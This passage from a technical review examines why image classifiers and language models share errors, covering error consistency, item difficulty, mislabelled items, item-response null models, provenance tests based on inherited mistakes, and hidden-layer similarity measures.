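In all three experiments, the networks' errors matched one another more closely than people's errors did. The highest error consistency on line drawings was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently. Pairs from the same design family scored higher on average, but pairs from different families also scored well above chance. The exact value of the highest score deserves little weight, because there were only 160 drawings and the highest score among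 120 pairs is usually partly due to luck.

CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, provided a more direct test of architecture. It has connections that feed signals back as well as forward, and it had the best Brain-Score result at the time. On the images with conflicting shapes and textures, its error consistency with people was 0.066, no better than the 0.068 of ResNet-50 or the 0.080 of AlexNet, a network from 2012. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 have clearly different architectures, but they were trained on the same photographs and made much the same mistakes, with an error consistency of 0.711. Unequal accuracy can lower the scores with people, but it cannot produce a score that high.

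*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to the 52 networks of the Model-VS-Human benchmark, 17 sets of altered images and 90 people. The networks now included vision transformers, which do not rely on scanning filters, and networks that had learned without labels. On sketches, most networks still made errors similar to one another's, whatever their architecture or training objective. The exceptions were some networks with far more training data, such as CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images. A few of these shared more errors with people than with standard networks. On 12 of the 17 image sets, however, even the networks that coped best with the distortions made errors quite unlike people's.

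Newer networks have not closed this gap. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 vision models and 19 people on six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. The best models matched or beat the best people, yet error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as in 2021. Li and colleagues conclude that the models use different strategies from people. Part of the gap may again come from unequal accuracy, because the best model was far more accurate than any person on three distortions.

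How closely people agree depends on the images. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans* (2026), error consistency between people was similar across distortion types when the images were moderately unusual, but varied more when they were extremely unusual. A model's error consistency with people is therefore best judged against the error consistency between people on the same images.

### Training data and architecture

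In the 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues suggest that such different networks make the same mistakes because they learn the same shortcuts, features that happen to predict the right category in the training images. Shortcuts like these led networks to label blond men "not blond". Any network flexible enough to use a shortcut will probably learn it, so two networks with the same training data should fail on the same images even if their architectures differ.

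This leads to two predictions. Changing the training data should reduce shared errors more than changing the architecture. And a change of architecture should matter most if it prevents the network from using the same shortcuts. To test both, they measured the error consistency of ResNet-50 with four other networks:

| Network compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylised images | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Conflicting shape and texture |
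|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16: different architecture, same data | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images: same architecture, different data | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| ViT-S: a flexible vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9: limited to small patches of the image | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

The stylised images are photographs repainted in the style of various paintings, which removes their original texture. Training on them lowered error consistency on every image set, although the drop was small for silhouettes. The second prediction also held on every set, but only narrowly on the images with conflicting cues.

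Some of these differences may come from gaps in accuracy. A network trained on stylised images should be much better at classifying them than one trained on ordinary photographs, and a large gap in accuracy limits how high error consistency can be. The score of 0.09 may therefore exaggerate how differently the two networks work. BagNet-9's scores have a similar problem if it is much less accurate than the others.

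Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, largely avoided this problem by matching accuracies. They collected 82 models but limited their main comparisons to those with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet. They paired each model with the same ResNet-50 and measured the share of images that exactly one of the two classified correctly. This share is one minus agreement in correctness, and it needs little correction for chance because the accuracies are so close.

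The share was lowest when the second model differed only in its initial weights. It was higher for models with different training settings, higher again for different architectures, and higher still for different training objectives. It was highest for models trained on different, usually much larger, datasets. This ordering fits the idea that models trained more similarly share more errors, but the effects of objective and dataset are hard to separate. Only two of the models differed in objective alone, and the pairs with the fewest shared errors tended to differ in both objective and data.

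The models' errors differed enough to make combining them useful. ResNet-50 was 76.5% accurate and ALIGN, which had learned from images and text from the web, was 75.5% accurate, but together they reached 83.4%. Combining two models helps only if the one that is right tends to be more confident, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that this happened more often as training methods diverged. A version of CLIP did better than ResNet-50 on human-made objects and worse on natural ones. Models that differed only in architecture also had different strengths, but these didn't follow such groups of categories.

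### Language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* is the largest study of shared errors among language models. It uses answers from two public leaderboards, as well as résumé ratings from 20 models. The data from Hugging Face's leaderboard cover 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The data from HELM, Stanford University's leaderboard, cover 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each.

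On Hugging Face, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with a chance level of 12.7%. On HELM the figures were 60% and 33%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face exceeded the chance level, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

To find out which pairs agreed most, the researchers used linear regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. They ran one regression on how often two models agree when both are wrong and another on how often they agree across all questions. The table gives the estimated increases in agreement. For accuracy, the increase is for two models that are each one standard deviation above average, compared with two average models.

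| Factor | Hugging Face, both wrong | Hugging Face, all questions | HELM, both wrong | HELM, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | 0.066 | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| Same architecture | 0.076 | 0.060 | not included | not included |
| Both models more accurate | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.136 | 0.172 |

Accuracy affects output agreement more than it affects agreement when both models are wrong, while a shared company or architecture affects output agreement less, as the objection to raw agreement predicts. On HELM, company and accuracy together account for 87% of the variation in output agreement, but only 61% of the variation in agreement when both models are wrong. Looking only at errors therefore better shows what the models have in common, but the effect of accuracy on HELM is still about six times as large as that of a shared company.

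Models of similar size also agreed more on their errors. On Hugging Face, a one-standard-deviation increase in size difference lowered agreement by about 0.02. For the résumé ratings, coming from the same company raised the correlation of residuals by an estimated 0.021, too small to distinguish from zero with only 190 pairs of models.

These estimates describe associations, and some of the factors overlap. Many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of other models, so two that share an architecture may also share inherited weights or training data. The regression also treats the 60,726 Hugging Face pairs as independent observations even though each model appears in 348 of them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the reported standard errors.

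Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which also processes images, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A close match is expected here, because Meta built the image model on a related language model. The Google and Writer models matched even more closely, at 99.87%. They gave different wrong answers on only about four of the roughly 3,100 questions that both got wrong, which is hard to explain by similar training alone. One model could be a version of the other, or the leaderboard could have recorded the same model twice, but it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

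The study also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews its top-ranked quarter of applicants. With 20 firms and independent random rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Not all of these rejections are necessarily shared errors, because some applicants may be unsuitable for the job.

### More capable models make more similar mistakes

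The effect of accuracy in these regressions could come from companies reusing their own best models. A company may train a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation) or continue training an older model instead of starting again. Either practice would make its models share errors. If these practices were more common among capable models, errors would appear to become more similar as capability increased.

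Goel and colleagues therefore compared only models from different developers. They divided 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the others in its group. Comparing models within the same group also limits the effect of unequal accuracy on CAPA. Average CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on two collections of difficult questions, and the trend also held within the subject categories of each collection.

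Reuse within a company cannot fully explain the result, but developers can also end up with similar models because they collect much of their training text from the same websites, and some train on answers generated by another company's model. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend among models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary results suggest that switching to a different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make errors more diverse. They judged question difficulty to be a minor factor.

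Similarity in errors also predicts how models grade one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key, and measured CAPA separately on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflected accuracy, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The remaining correlation probably arises because a judge that holds the same mistaken belief as the model it grades will mark the mistake as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports the same problem on the leaderboards, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

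### Models with known ancestry

A more demanding test of shared errors is whether they can identify models known to be related. Developers often create a new language model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The new model starts with all of its parent's weights. A similarity measure that detects what two models have in common should therefore score a parent and its child higher than two models trained separately.

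*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test of this kind that needs only the models' outputs. The test gives the suspected parent and child the same short, random prompts and counts how often both produce the same next piece of text. It avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would complete the same way. This serves the same purpose as dropping questions that both models get right.

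The test checks whether the suspected child agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any of several control models known not to be its parents. It doesn't use a fixed threshold for suspicious agreement. Suppose the child matches the suspected parent on 400 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 300. Chance would almost never produce such a gap. If the child matched the suspected parent on only 320, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, so the test would not report a relationship. The test also adjusts for the number of controls to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%.

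The controls set the baseline for expected agreement, as the assumption of independent errors does in error consistency. Unlike that assumption, they account for the common phrases, well-known facts and popular misconceptions on which even unrelated models agree. The child's agreement with the controls includes these, so the test measures only what the child and its suspected parent share beyond them.

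On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90–95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. According to Nikolić and colleagues, the test can miss a child if heavy fine-tuning has changed its answers too much, or if one of the controls comes from the same parent. It can also report a false relationship if two separately developed models have similar data or a similar specialised purpose, such as medical diagnosis. Unsuitable controls make this more likely. If the controls for two programming models are general-purpose models, ordinary similarity between programming models will look like ancestry.

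### Inherited mistakes

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a later method that relies specifically on wrong answers. Its name comes from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars trace the copying of a text through the variants that copies inherit. The method starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and drops those the source model answers correctly. From the rest, it selects 40 on which the source confidently gives the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model rarely gives that answer. A suspect model's score is how often it repeats the source's wrong answers.

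One example shows how much the choice of questions matters. The source was Qwen-2.5-7B, and the suspects were a fine-tuned version of it and an unrelated model, Qwen3-1.7B. On 40 random questions, the fine-tuned version chose the same option as the source 32 times and the unrelated model 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the figures were 39 and 10. Random guessing among four options would produce ten matches on average. The method selected the questions without using either suspect's answers, so the 39 matches are evidence that the fine-tuned model inherited the source's mistakes.

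Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. A randomly chosen related pair scored higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair 96.7% of the time (the AUC), compared with 50% for guessing. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated pairs, the method detected 87.8% of the related ones. The related models included fine-tuned, compressed, merged and distilled models.

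The earlier test by Nikolić and colleagues did much worse on these pairs, with an AUC of 55.6%, mainly because some models received the questions as plain text and others in a chat format, which changed the form of their responses. When every model received plain text, the earlier test's AUC rose to 98.8%, slightly above the newer method's 96.5%, though the newer method still detected more related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Output agreement can therefore be an excellent guide to ancestry when models receive questions in the same format, but almost useless when they don't.

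### From shared errors to a shared origin

The ancestry tests show that related models share more errors than unrelated ones. Investigators usually want to infer a relationship from shared errors, and the reliability of that inference also depends on how common related models are. In the 770 pairs, a false-alarm rate of 1% means that about 7 unrelated pairs exceed the threshold along with 86 related ones, so about 93% of the flagged pairs are related. If someone screened 100,000 models of which only 100 came from the source, the same method would flag about 88 of those 100 and about 1,000 unrelated models, so only about 8% of the flagged models would be related. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a high score as the only basis for an accusation.

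The inference also depends on which errors the models share. The newer method looks for mistakes peculiar to one source, whereas the rate of agreement when both models are wrong also includes mistakes that many models make. The models on HELM could therefore average 60% agreement even if most of them have no common ancestor. They may have been trained on the same misleading web pages, or the questions may have one wrong option that looks more plausible than the others.

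Shared errors alone do not show that two models work the same way. A fine-tuned model probably still works much like its parent, because it starts with the parent's weights, but these tests examine only its answers. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 made many of the same mistakes on line drawings even though neither inherited weights from the other. They may have learned the same shortcuts from ImageNet, or some of the drawings may have been hard to recognise.

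## Whether shared errors come from the networks or from the test

Error consistency cannot distinguish shared shortcuts from hard items, because under its null model a network is equally likely to fail on every item. Real tests mix easy and hard items, which is enough to make networks' errors coincide more often than the null model predicts.

### How hard items make errors coincide

Let h be an item's difficulty, meaning the share of networks in some population that get it wrong. Pick two networks at random from that population, and suppose that on any given item their failures are independent. Both then fail on the item with probability h². Over the whole test, the chance that both fail is the average of h², which by the definition of variance is

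average of h² = e² + Var(h),

where e is the average of h and therefore the average error rate. The null model behind error consistency expects only e², so differences in difficulty add Var(h) to the rate of shared failures. Putting this into the formula for error consistency gives

error consistency = Var(h) / [e(1 − e)].

Suppose that every network is always right on 80% of the items and has an even chance on the other 20%. Each network is then 90% accurate. Two of them both fail on 5% of the items, five times the 1% that independent errors would produce, and their error consistency is 0.04/0.09, or 0.44. These extra shared failures come entirely from the items, because nothing else connects the two networks. The same effect could explain the pair of language models with 60 shared failures in 1,000 questions and an error consistency of 0.56, if models like them fail 60% of the time on a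 sixth of the questions and never on the rest.

If all networks fail on exactly the same items, error consistency is 1. Item difficulty can therefore explain any positive score between equally accurate networks, but it cannot explain a negative score between networks from the same population, because the variance of difficulty is never negative. For networks from two populations, the extra term is the covariance of their item difficulties, h₁ and h₂, which can be negative. For example, suppose each network has a 50% chance of failing on each item in its own 20% of the test and never fails on the rest. If the two sets of items do not overlap, the networks never fail together and their error consistency is −0.11.

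In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee derived this effect for computer programs. Engineers hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and taking a vote among their outputs. Eckhardt and Lee showed that independently written programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every input is equally hard. A year later Knight and Leveson reported an experiment with 27 programs, written independently at two universities from one specification. They ran each program on a million test inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but more than one failed on far more inputs than would be expected if their failures were independent.

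Image classifiers behave as if the order of images from easiest to hardest were much the same for all of them. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* compares 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and measures how often the less accurate one is right on an image that the more accurate one gets wrong. If two classifiers had accuracies of 70% and 80% and made independent errors, this would happen on 14% of images. It happened on less than 9% of images for every real pair, and on less than 5% for 76% of pairs. If it never happened, one could order the images so that each classifier was right on every image up to some point and wrong on every image after it.

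A common scale of difficulty would produce that pattern, which the paper calls dominance. But the pattern would also appear if all the classifiers learned the same features in the same order and the better ones got further. The paper leaves open whether the similarity comes from the training data, the kinds of model or something else.

### Wrong labels bring back the accuracy bias

Comparing errors instead of outputs removes the correct answers from the comparison only if the labels are correct. As with the human résumé ratings, noise in a label shifts both networks' residuals by the same amount. If the noise has variance n, and each network's own errors have variance E and are unrelated to the other's, the residuals still have a correlation of n/(n + E). For example, when n = 0.04 and E = 0.01, the correlation is 0.8.

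The correlation also rises as the networks improve. If E falls to 0.0025, the correlation becomes 0.94, and for perfect networks it is 1, because the only measured errors left come from the labels. Error correlation is therefore biased in the same way as raw agreement, except that the bias comes from noise in the labels instead of from the true values.

Classifiers are affected in the same way. Suppose that a test has two options per item and that 1% of its labels are wrong. Two classifiers with truly independent errors would then get these scores:

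| True accuracy of both classifiers | Measured error consistency |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.07 |
| 99% | 0.49 |
| 99.9% | 0.91 |

An accurate classifier is almost always marked wrong on a mislabelled item, so the item acts like an extremely hard one. At 90% accuracy, the effect is small because real mistakes far outnumber wrong labels, but at 99%, half of the apparent mistakes are correct answers. Labels that are good enough for ranking mediocre networks by accuracy can therefore be useless for deciding whether excellent ones share errors.

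### Adding difficulty to the null model

Since differences in difficulty inflate shared errors, an obvious remedy is to build difficulty into the null model. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, do this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. ("Monoculture" is a common name for a situation in which models agree more than they should.) In its simplest form, the chance that model j gets item i right is

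Φ(aᵢsⱼ + dᵢ),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The ability sⱼ belongs to the model. The other two numbers belong to the item: dᵢ sets how easy it is, and aᵢ sets how strongly success on it depends on ability. Once these numbers are fixed, the null model treats the successes and failures of different models as independent.

Jo and colleagues estimate all the numbers from a table of which models got which items right. They then subtract each predicted probability of a right answer from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and correlate these residuals between pairs of models. A shared failure on an easy item counts for much more than one on a hard item. If two models each had a 90% chance of being right and both failed, the product of their residuals is 0.81, compared with 0.04 if each had a 20% chance.

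They applied this to the two leaderboards from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, HELM with 72 models and Hugging Face with 451, and compared four null models on each. The first two, from earlier work, were the chance level for agreement when both models are wrong and the expected agreement in CAPA. The third was an item response model in which every item had the same difficulty, and the fourth let difficulty vary. Under the first three, most pairs of models appeared to share many errors. Under the fourth, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

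This analysis treated each answer option as a separate item, which a model got right by choosing the correct option or by not choosing a wrong one. A tempting wrong option therefore had its own difficulty, so the null model could account for the models' tendency to choose it. Treating each question as a single item gave much the same results.

This conclusion seems to conflict with that of Goel and colleagues, who thought difficulty was a minor factor because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Both findings can be right. Goel and colleagues wanted to know whether difficulty explained why more capable models make more similar mistakes. The inflation that Jo and colleagues removed depends on how much difficulty varies within a test, so there would be none if all the questions were equally hard. A small difference in similarity between harder and easier questions is therefore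 weak evidence of how much mixing them raises the overall score.

### Which models set the difficulty

Jo and colleagues stop short of concluding that language models share far fewer errors than earlier studies reported, because the difficulty values in their null model come from the same models whose similarity is in question.

If every model in a dataset is a copy of one network, then on each item all the copies are right or all are wrong. The item response model can fit this almost perfectly by making some items extremely easy and the rest extremely hard. The residuals are then close to zero, so they indicate no similarity even though the models are identical.

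A milder version of this happens in any dataset. The fitting procedure sets each item's difficulty so that the models' residuals on that item roughly cancel. The average correlation over all pairs is therefore near zero or slightly below it, whatever the models have in common. A near-zero average is poor evidence that models are independent, though the method can still detect pairs that share more errors than others.

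Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by changing which models they included in the fit. One experiment used 57 small models that predicted from census-style data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. When the researchers fitted the null model to the forests alone, the forests' errors seemed uncorrelated, even though all of them were built in much the same way. This was because the fit measured difficulty for random forests specifically. When the researchers added logistic regressions and small neural networks, the fit measured difficulty more generally, and the correlations among the forests appeared. The same happened with OpenAI's models on HELM as the researchers added models from other companies.

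The last step with the income data added 25 artificial models, each of which was right at random with its own fixed probability. This further increased the correlations among the forests, but the increase is harder to interpret. Adding varied models helps if their accuracy depends on the item, but each artificial model was equally likely to get any item right, so including them pulled the estimated difficulties together. That would raise the correlations among real models, and can make them appear to share structure, even if the only thing linking them were that some people's incomes are hard to predict.

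### A null model that explains everything

Jo and colleagues also prove that for any pattern of agreement, there is a null model that accounts for it. With three models, there are only eight possible combinations of right and wrong on an item. If the items are sorted into eight types, one for each combination, an item's type determines every model's result, and no correlation is left to explain. For m models, the number of types is at most 2ᵐ.

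Networks may differ in several abilities, such as algebra and reading, so a null model could reasonably give each network two ability scores, or ten. When Jo and colleagues increased the number from 1 to 64, the unexplained correlations shrank towards zero on both leaderboards. Researchers will therefore see shared errors everywhere if the null model is too simple and none if it is too flexible. They can't choose the right factors by checking how well the null model fits the data, because a more flexible one always fits at least as well.

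They therefore recommend basing the null model on a theory of what should count as ordinary agreement. If the question is whether two companies' models fail together for reasons other than ability, the null model should include ability but leave out the company. The researcher should also choose a varied set of models and items, repeat the analysis with every reasonable null model, and investigate any differences between the results. Another of their theorems supports using a varied set, because it shows that the estimated abilities and difficulties are more stable when the models and items differ in more independent ways.

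Jo and colleagues estimated two abilities for each model and looked at how the models were distributed. On HELM the models lay almost along a line that followed overall accuracy. This could mean that ability and difficulty explain all the shared errors, or that the leaderboard has too little variety to reveal anything else. On Hugging Face the models formed two clusters, which matched their contributor, model family or method of development rather than their accuracy or strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues concluded that the null model for Hugging Face should not include a second ability, and that the models there share errors beyond what ability and difficulty explain.

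This conclusion is more secure than one based on the average correlation. All the Hugging Face models answered the same questions, so a difficulty scale common to all of them cannot explain why models of shared origin resemble each other more than they resemble other models. The conclusion also fits the earlier regressions, in which a shared architecture or company raised agreement on wrong answers.

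### Attractive wrong answers

Difficulty affects whether networks fail. Another property of an item affects how they fail. If one wrong option looks much more plausible than the others, independent networks will often choose it. When two networks fail on a question, and each picks wrong option i with probability wᵢ, their answers match with probability

m = Σ wᵢ².

If two models fail independently and are equally likely to choose any of three wrong options, the probability m that they choose the same one is a third. If both choose one option in 90% of their failures and each of the others in 5%, m is 0.815. Two models can therefore agree very often when both are wrong, without any link between them.

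Shared errors can depend heavily on the questions, as a test of Colombian law illustrates. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The baseline for this figure depends on how it was calculated. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. But if the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, the baseline is higher, because a question that only one model missed automatically counts as 100%.

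A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on about 98%. Manrique and colleagues attribute the shortfall to shared misconceptions, but hard questions would also cause a shortfall, because the vote is wrong when most of the models are wrong. All 15 models were right on 95 questions, and all were wrong on five.

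At most one model correctly answered each of the ten hardest questions, and the errors probably had several causes. Two questions depended on a government resolution that the models had not been given, and one on a court ruling too recent for their training data. In two others the correct answer was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose a specific option. One concerned a contested legal doctrine. Another contained a misprint, an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Most of these causes are in the test, but the preference for specific options could be a tendency that the models share.

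Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. The groups reflected the models' accuracy more than which company made them. The researchers took this as a sign that shared competence matters more than shared training. But accurate models often agree because they give the same correct answers, even if their errors are unrelated, so the grouping is weak evidence for that conclusion.

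Models can also match because they choose some positions in the list of options more often than others. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that two OpenAI models chose option D on only about 15% of a set of science questions, regardless of which answer was there. Two models that both avoid D will match more often because they are choosing among fewer options. To account for this, Ding took the questions that two models both got wrong and shuffled which wrong answer belonged to which question. This preserves how often each model chose each letter but breaks any link to the content, much as shuffled captions gave a baseline for CKA. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Anthropic models on 46 questions.

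| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected after shuffling | Chance of a match rate this high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

The numbers are small, but letter preferences are an unlikely explanation for the first two results. Shuffling cannot rule out attractive wrong answers, because it breaks every link between answers and questions, including the appeal of a particular option on a particular question. Wrong labels also remain possible. On six questions, all four models were wrong, including one where the official answer was B and every model answered D. Ding mentions flawed test items, along with shared misconceptions and biases from similar training text.

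A better baseline would measure how attractive the wrong answers to each question are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate this from other models. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks five times each. For every pair, they took the cases in which at least one model was wrong and calculated the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. If e₁ and e₂ are the models' error rates, the expected share is

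m × e₁e₂ / (e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂).

The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. Tieman and Markou estimate m, the chance that two wrong answers match, from the other 36 models' answers to the same questions. If those models nearly always choose the same wrong option, m is high, and choosing that option too adds little to the pair's score. They then scale the excess as in error consistency.

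The remaining excess averaged 0.167 among the pairs whose writing was most similar by one measure, and 0.086 among the least similar. An excess of this size does not prove a link between models, because the formula corrects less fully for difficulty than for attractive answers. It combines the models' overall error rates as if failures were spread evenly over the questions. In the earlier example, where networks have even odds on 20% of the items, the scaled excess would be 0.30 even if every failing network chose the same wrong option, making m equal to 1.

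Differences between pairs of models are more informative. To measure how similarly models write, Tieman and Markou collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They ran pairs of responses through a file compressor, which produces a smaller file when two texts have patterns in common, and removed the part of the result that scrambled text could reproduce. Pairs that wrote less similarly shared fewer failures on the benchmarks, after adjustment for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning. The rank correlation between dissimilarity of writing and shared failures averaged a modest −0.216 and was negative on all ten benchmarks. Every pair was tested on the same questions, so the difficulty of those questions cannot easily explain why some pairs shared more failures than others.

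### Errors with a direction

Numerical answers allow a different check because they can be too high or too low. If hard questions only made errors larger, two models would err in opposite directions as often as in the same direction, and their errors would not correlate.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 language models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The main set had 529 questions, and the models gave about 2.5 million answers. The researchers measured each error in powers of ten, so an estimate a hundred times too high had an error of 2. They then averaged each model's errors on each question and correlated these averages between models.

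Part of the similarity arose because all the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which pulled their estimates towards about a million. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, the correlation between two models' errors was still between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on the method. The models therefore tended to miss in the same direction on a typical question, which the question merely being hard does not explain.

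Wrong labels would shift every model's measured error in the same direction, so Fortuna and Bertalanič checked the official answers. They flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly mislabelled, but removing these changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Label errors are probably not the main cause of the shared errors, unless the check missed many of them. The wording of a question could still mislead every model, or the models could have read the same misleading figures during training. The researchers do not claim to know which. Models from the same family were not clearly more similar than others, so whatever causes the correlation seems to affect all 15.

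### When difficulty is itself something the networks share

The same study shows the central problem by comparing a language model with itself. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers to the same question can differ. Across all the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. For a fixed question within a single run of the experiment, the correlation was between −0.010 and 0.032. Under a null model that included the language model's own average error on each question, the language model would therefore appear unrelated to itself.

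The same puzzle arises with trained classifiers. Few pairs of networks have more in common than two with the same design and training data but independently chosen random seeds. Yet their failures are independent given the image, because only the seeds can make their results on it differ. Everything the networks share appears as the image's "difficulty" for networks of that kind.

An item's difficulty therefore depends on the population of networks being tested. For example, on images with conflicting shapes and textures, people named the correct shape far more often than ResNet-50 did. Under a null model fitted to ImageNet classifiers, these images would count as hard, and the classifiers' common mistakes would be expected. Under a null model fitted to people, most of the images would count as fairly easy, and the same mistakes would be unexpected and suggest that the classifiers rely on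 texture. The shared errors come from both the test and the networks, because the images were made to contain misleading texture and the classifiers had learned to rely on texture.

How much the source of shared errors matters depends on what the correlation is used for. Someone who uses one network to check another needs to know how often both will fail on the inputs they will meet. When both fail, the error goes unnoticed whether it comes from a hard input or from shared training, so subtracting difficulty would understate the risk. Wrong labels should still be corrected for, because the networks were right on those items. Someone who wants to infer shared structure does need to subtract difficulty, but only the part that would also affect networks built and trained in other ways.

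### Experiments that could separate the causes

One way to estimate how hard test items are is to give them to people. If several networks make the same mistake on photographs that nearly everyone recognises, the cause is probably not that the photographs are too blurred or ambiguous. Researchers would need many people's results on each item, since an average score for the whole test doesn't show which items are hard. People's mistakes are weaker evidence that an item is inherently hard. People may fail on a legal question because they have never read the statute, or on an image because they saw it for only a fifth of a second, and neither reason necessarily applies to a network. The cause of shared errors on items that people also find hard would therefore remain unclear.

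Auditing the labels would remove the noise in the scoring. Auditors should not see the networks' answers, which might sway them, and they should check both a random sample of items and the items on which many networks disagree with the label. Checking only the apparent failures would miss shared errors that match a wrong label, because the test counts them as correct. An audit should also look for missing documents and misprints like those in the Colombian test.

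The most direct approach is to train many networks with each of two methods, then record how often the networks from each method fail on every item. These failure rates are the item's two difficulties, h₁ and h₂. Suppose that under each method, networks have a 50% chance of failing on 20% of the items and get the rest right, so their accuracy is 90%. Suppose also that only half of these hard items are the same for both methods. Two networks trained by the same method then have an error consistency of 0.44, while two trained by different methods have 0.17. The difference must come from the training, because the items and accuracies are the same.

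The remaining 0.17 could come from the items or from something both training methods share, such as data from the same websites. If the shared errors persist across networks with different data, designs and objectives, the items become a more plausible cause. Geirhos and colleagues and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues have already varied some of these factors in their comparisons of image classifiers.

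Researchers could also check a given null model by deliberately causing shared errors. They might add a misleading cue, such as a coloured border that usually accompanies one category, to the training data of some networks but not others. They would then test both groups on examples where the border sometimes appears on the wrong category. Since they would know in advance which shared errors came from training, they could see whether these errors are detected under the null model or counted as effects of test difficulty.

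## Whether networks with the same outputs work the same way inside

Even if researchers corrected perfectly for accuracy, difficulty and wrong labels, they would still be comparing only outputs. Two networks can give the same output for every possible input but compute it through different hidden layers, and a very small network is enough to prove this.

### One function, two hidden layers

Networks A and B each have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden neurons and one output. Both are linear, meaning that each layer only multiplies its input by a weight matrix, so the output is W₂W₁x. Both compute x₁ + x₂. A's hidden neurons compute 3x₁ and x₂, and its output layer adds a third of the first to the second. B's hidden neurons compute x₁ and 3x₂, and its output layer adds the first to a third of the second.

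| Item | Input | Hidden layer of A | Hidden layer of B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, −1 | 3, −1 | 1, −3 | 0 |
| 3 | −1, 1 | −3, 1 | −1, 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −1, −1 | −3, −1 | −1, −3 | −2 |

The general recipe is to insert an invertible matrix Q and its inverse between the layers:

W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁).

The new hidden layer is the old one multiplied by Q, which divides the first neuron's activation by 3 and multiplies the second's by 3. The new output weights undo this change, so the outputs stay the same.

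The output correlation is 1, but the hidden layers arrange the items differently. In A, item 1 has a similarity of 8 with item 2 and −8 with item 3, and in B these values are swapped. CKA, which compares such arrangements, is 0.22, while CCA, which ignores stretching, is still 1.

Identical hidden representations also don't guarantee correlated outputs. Suppose a third network has A's hidden layer but subtracts x₂ instead of adding it. Its hidden representation is identical to A's, so their CKA is 1. Its outputs for the four items are 0, 2, −2 and 0, which are uncorrelated with A's.

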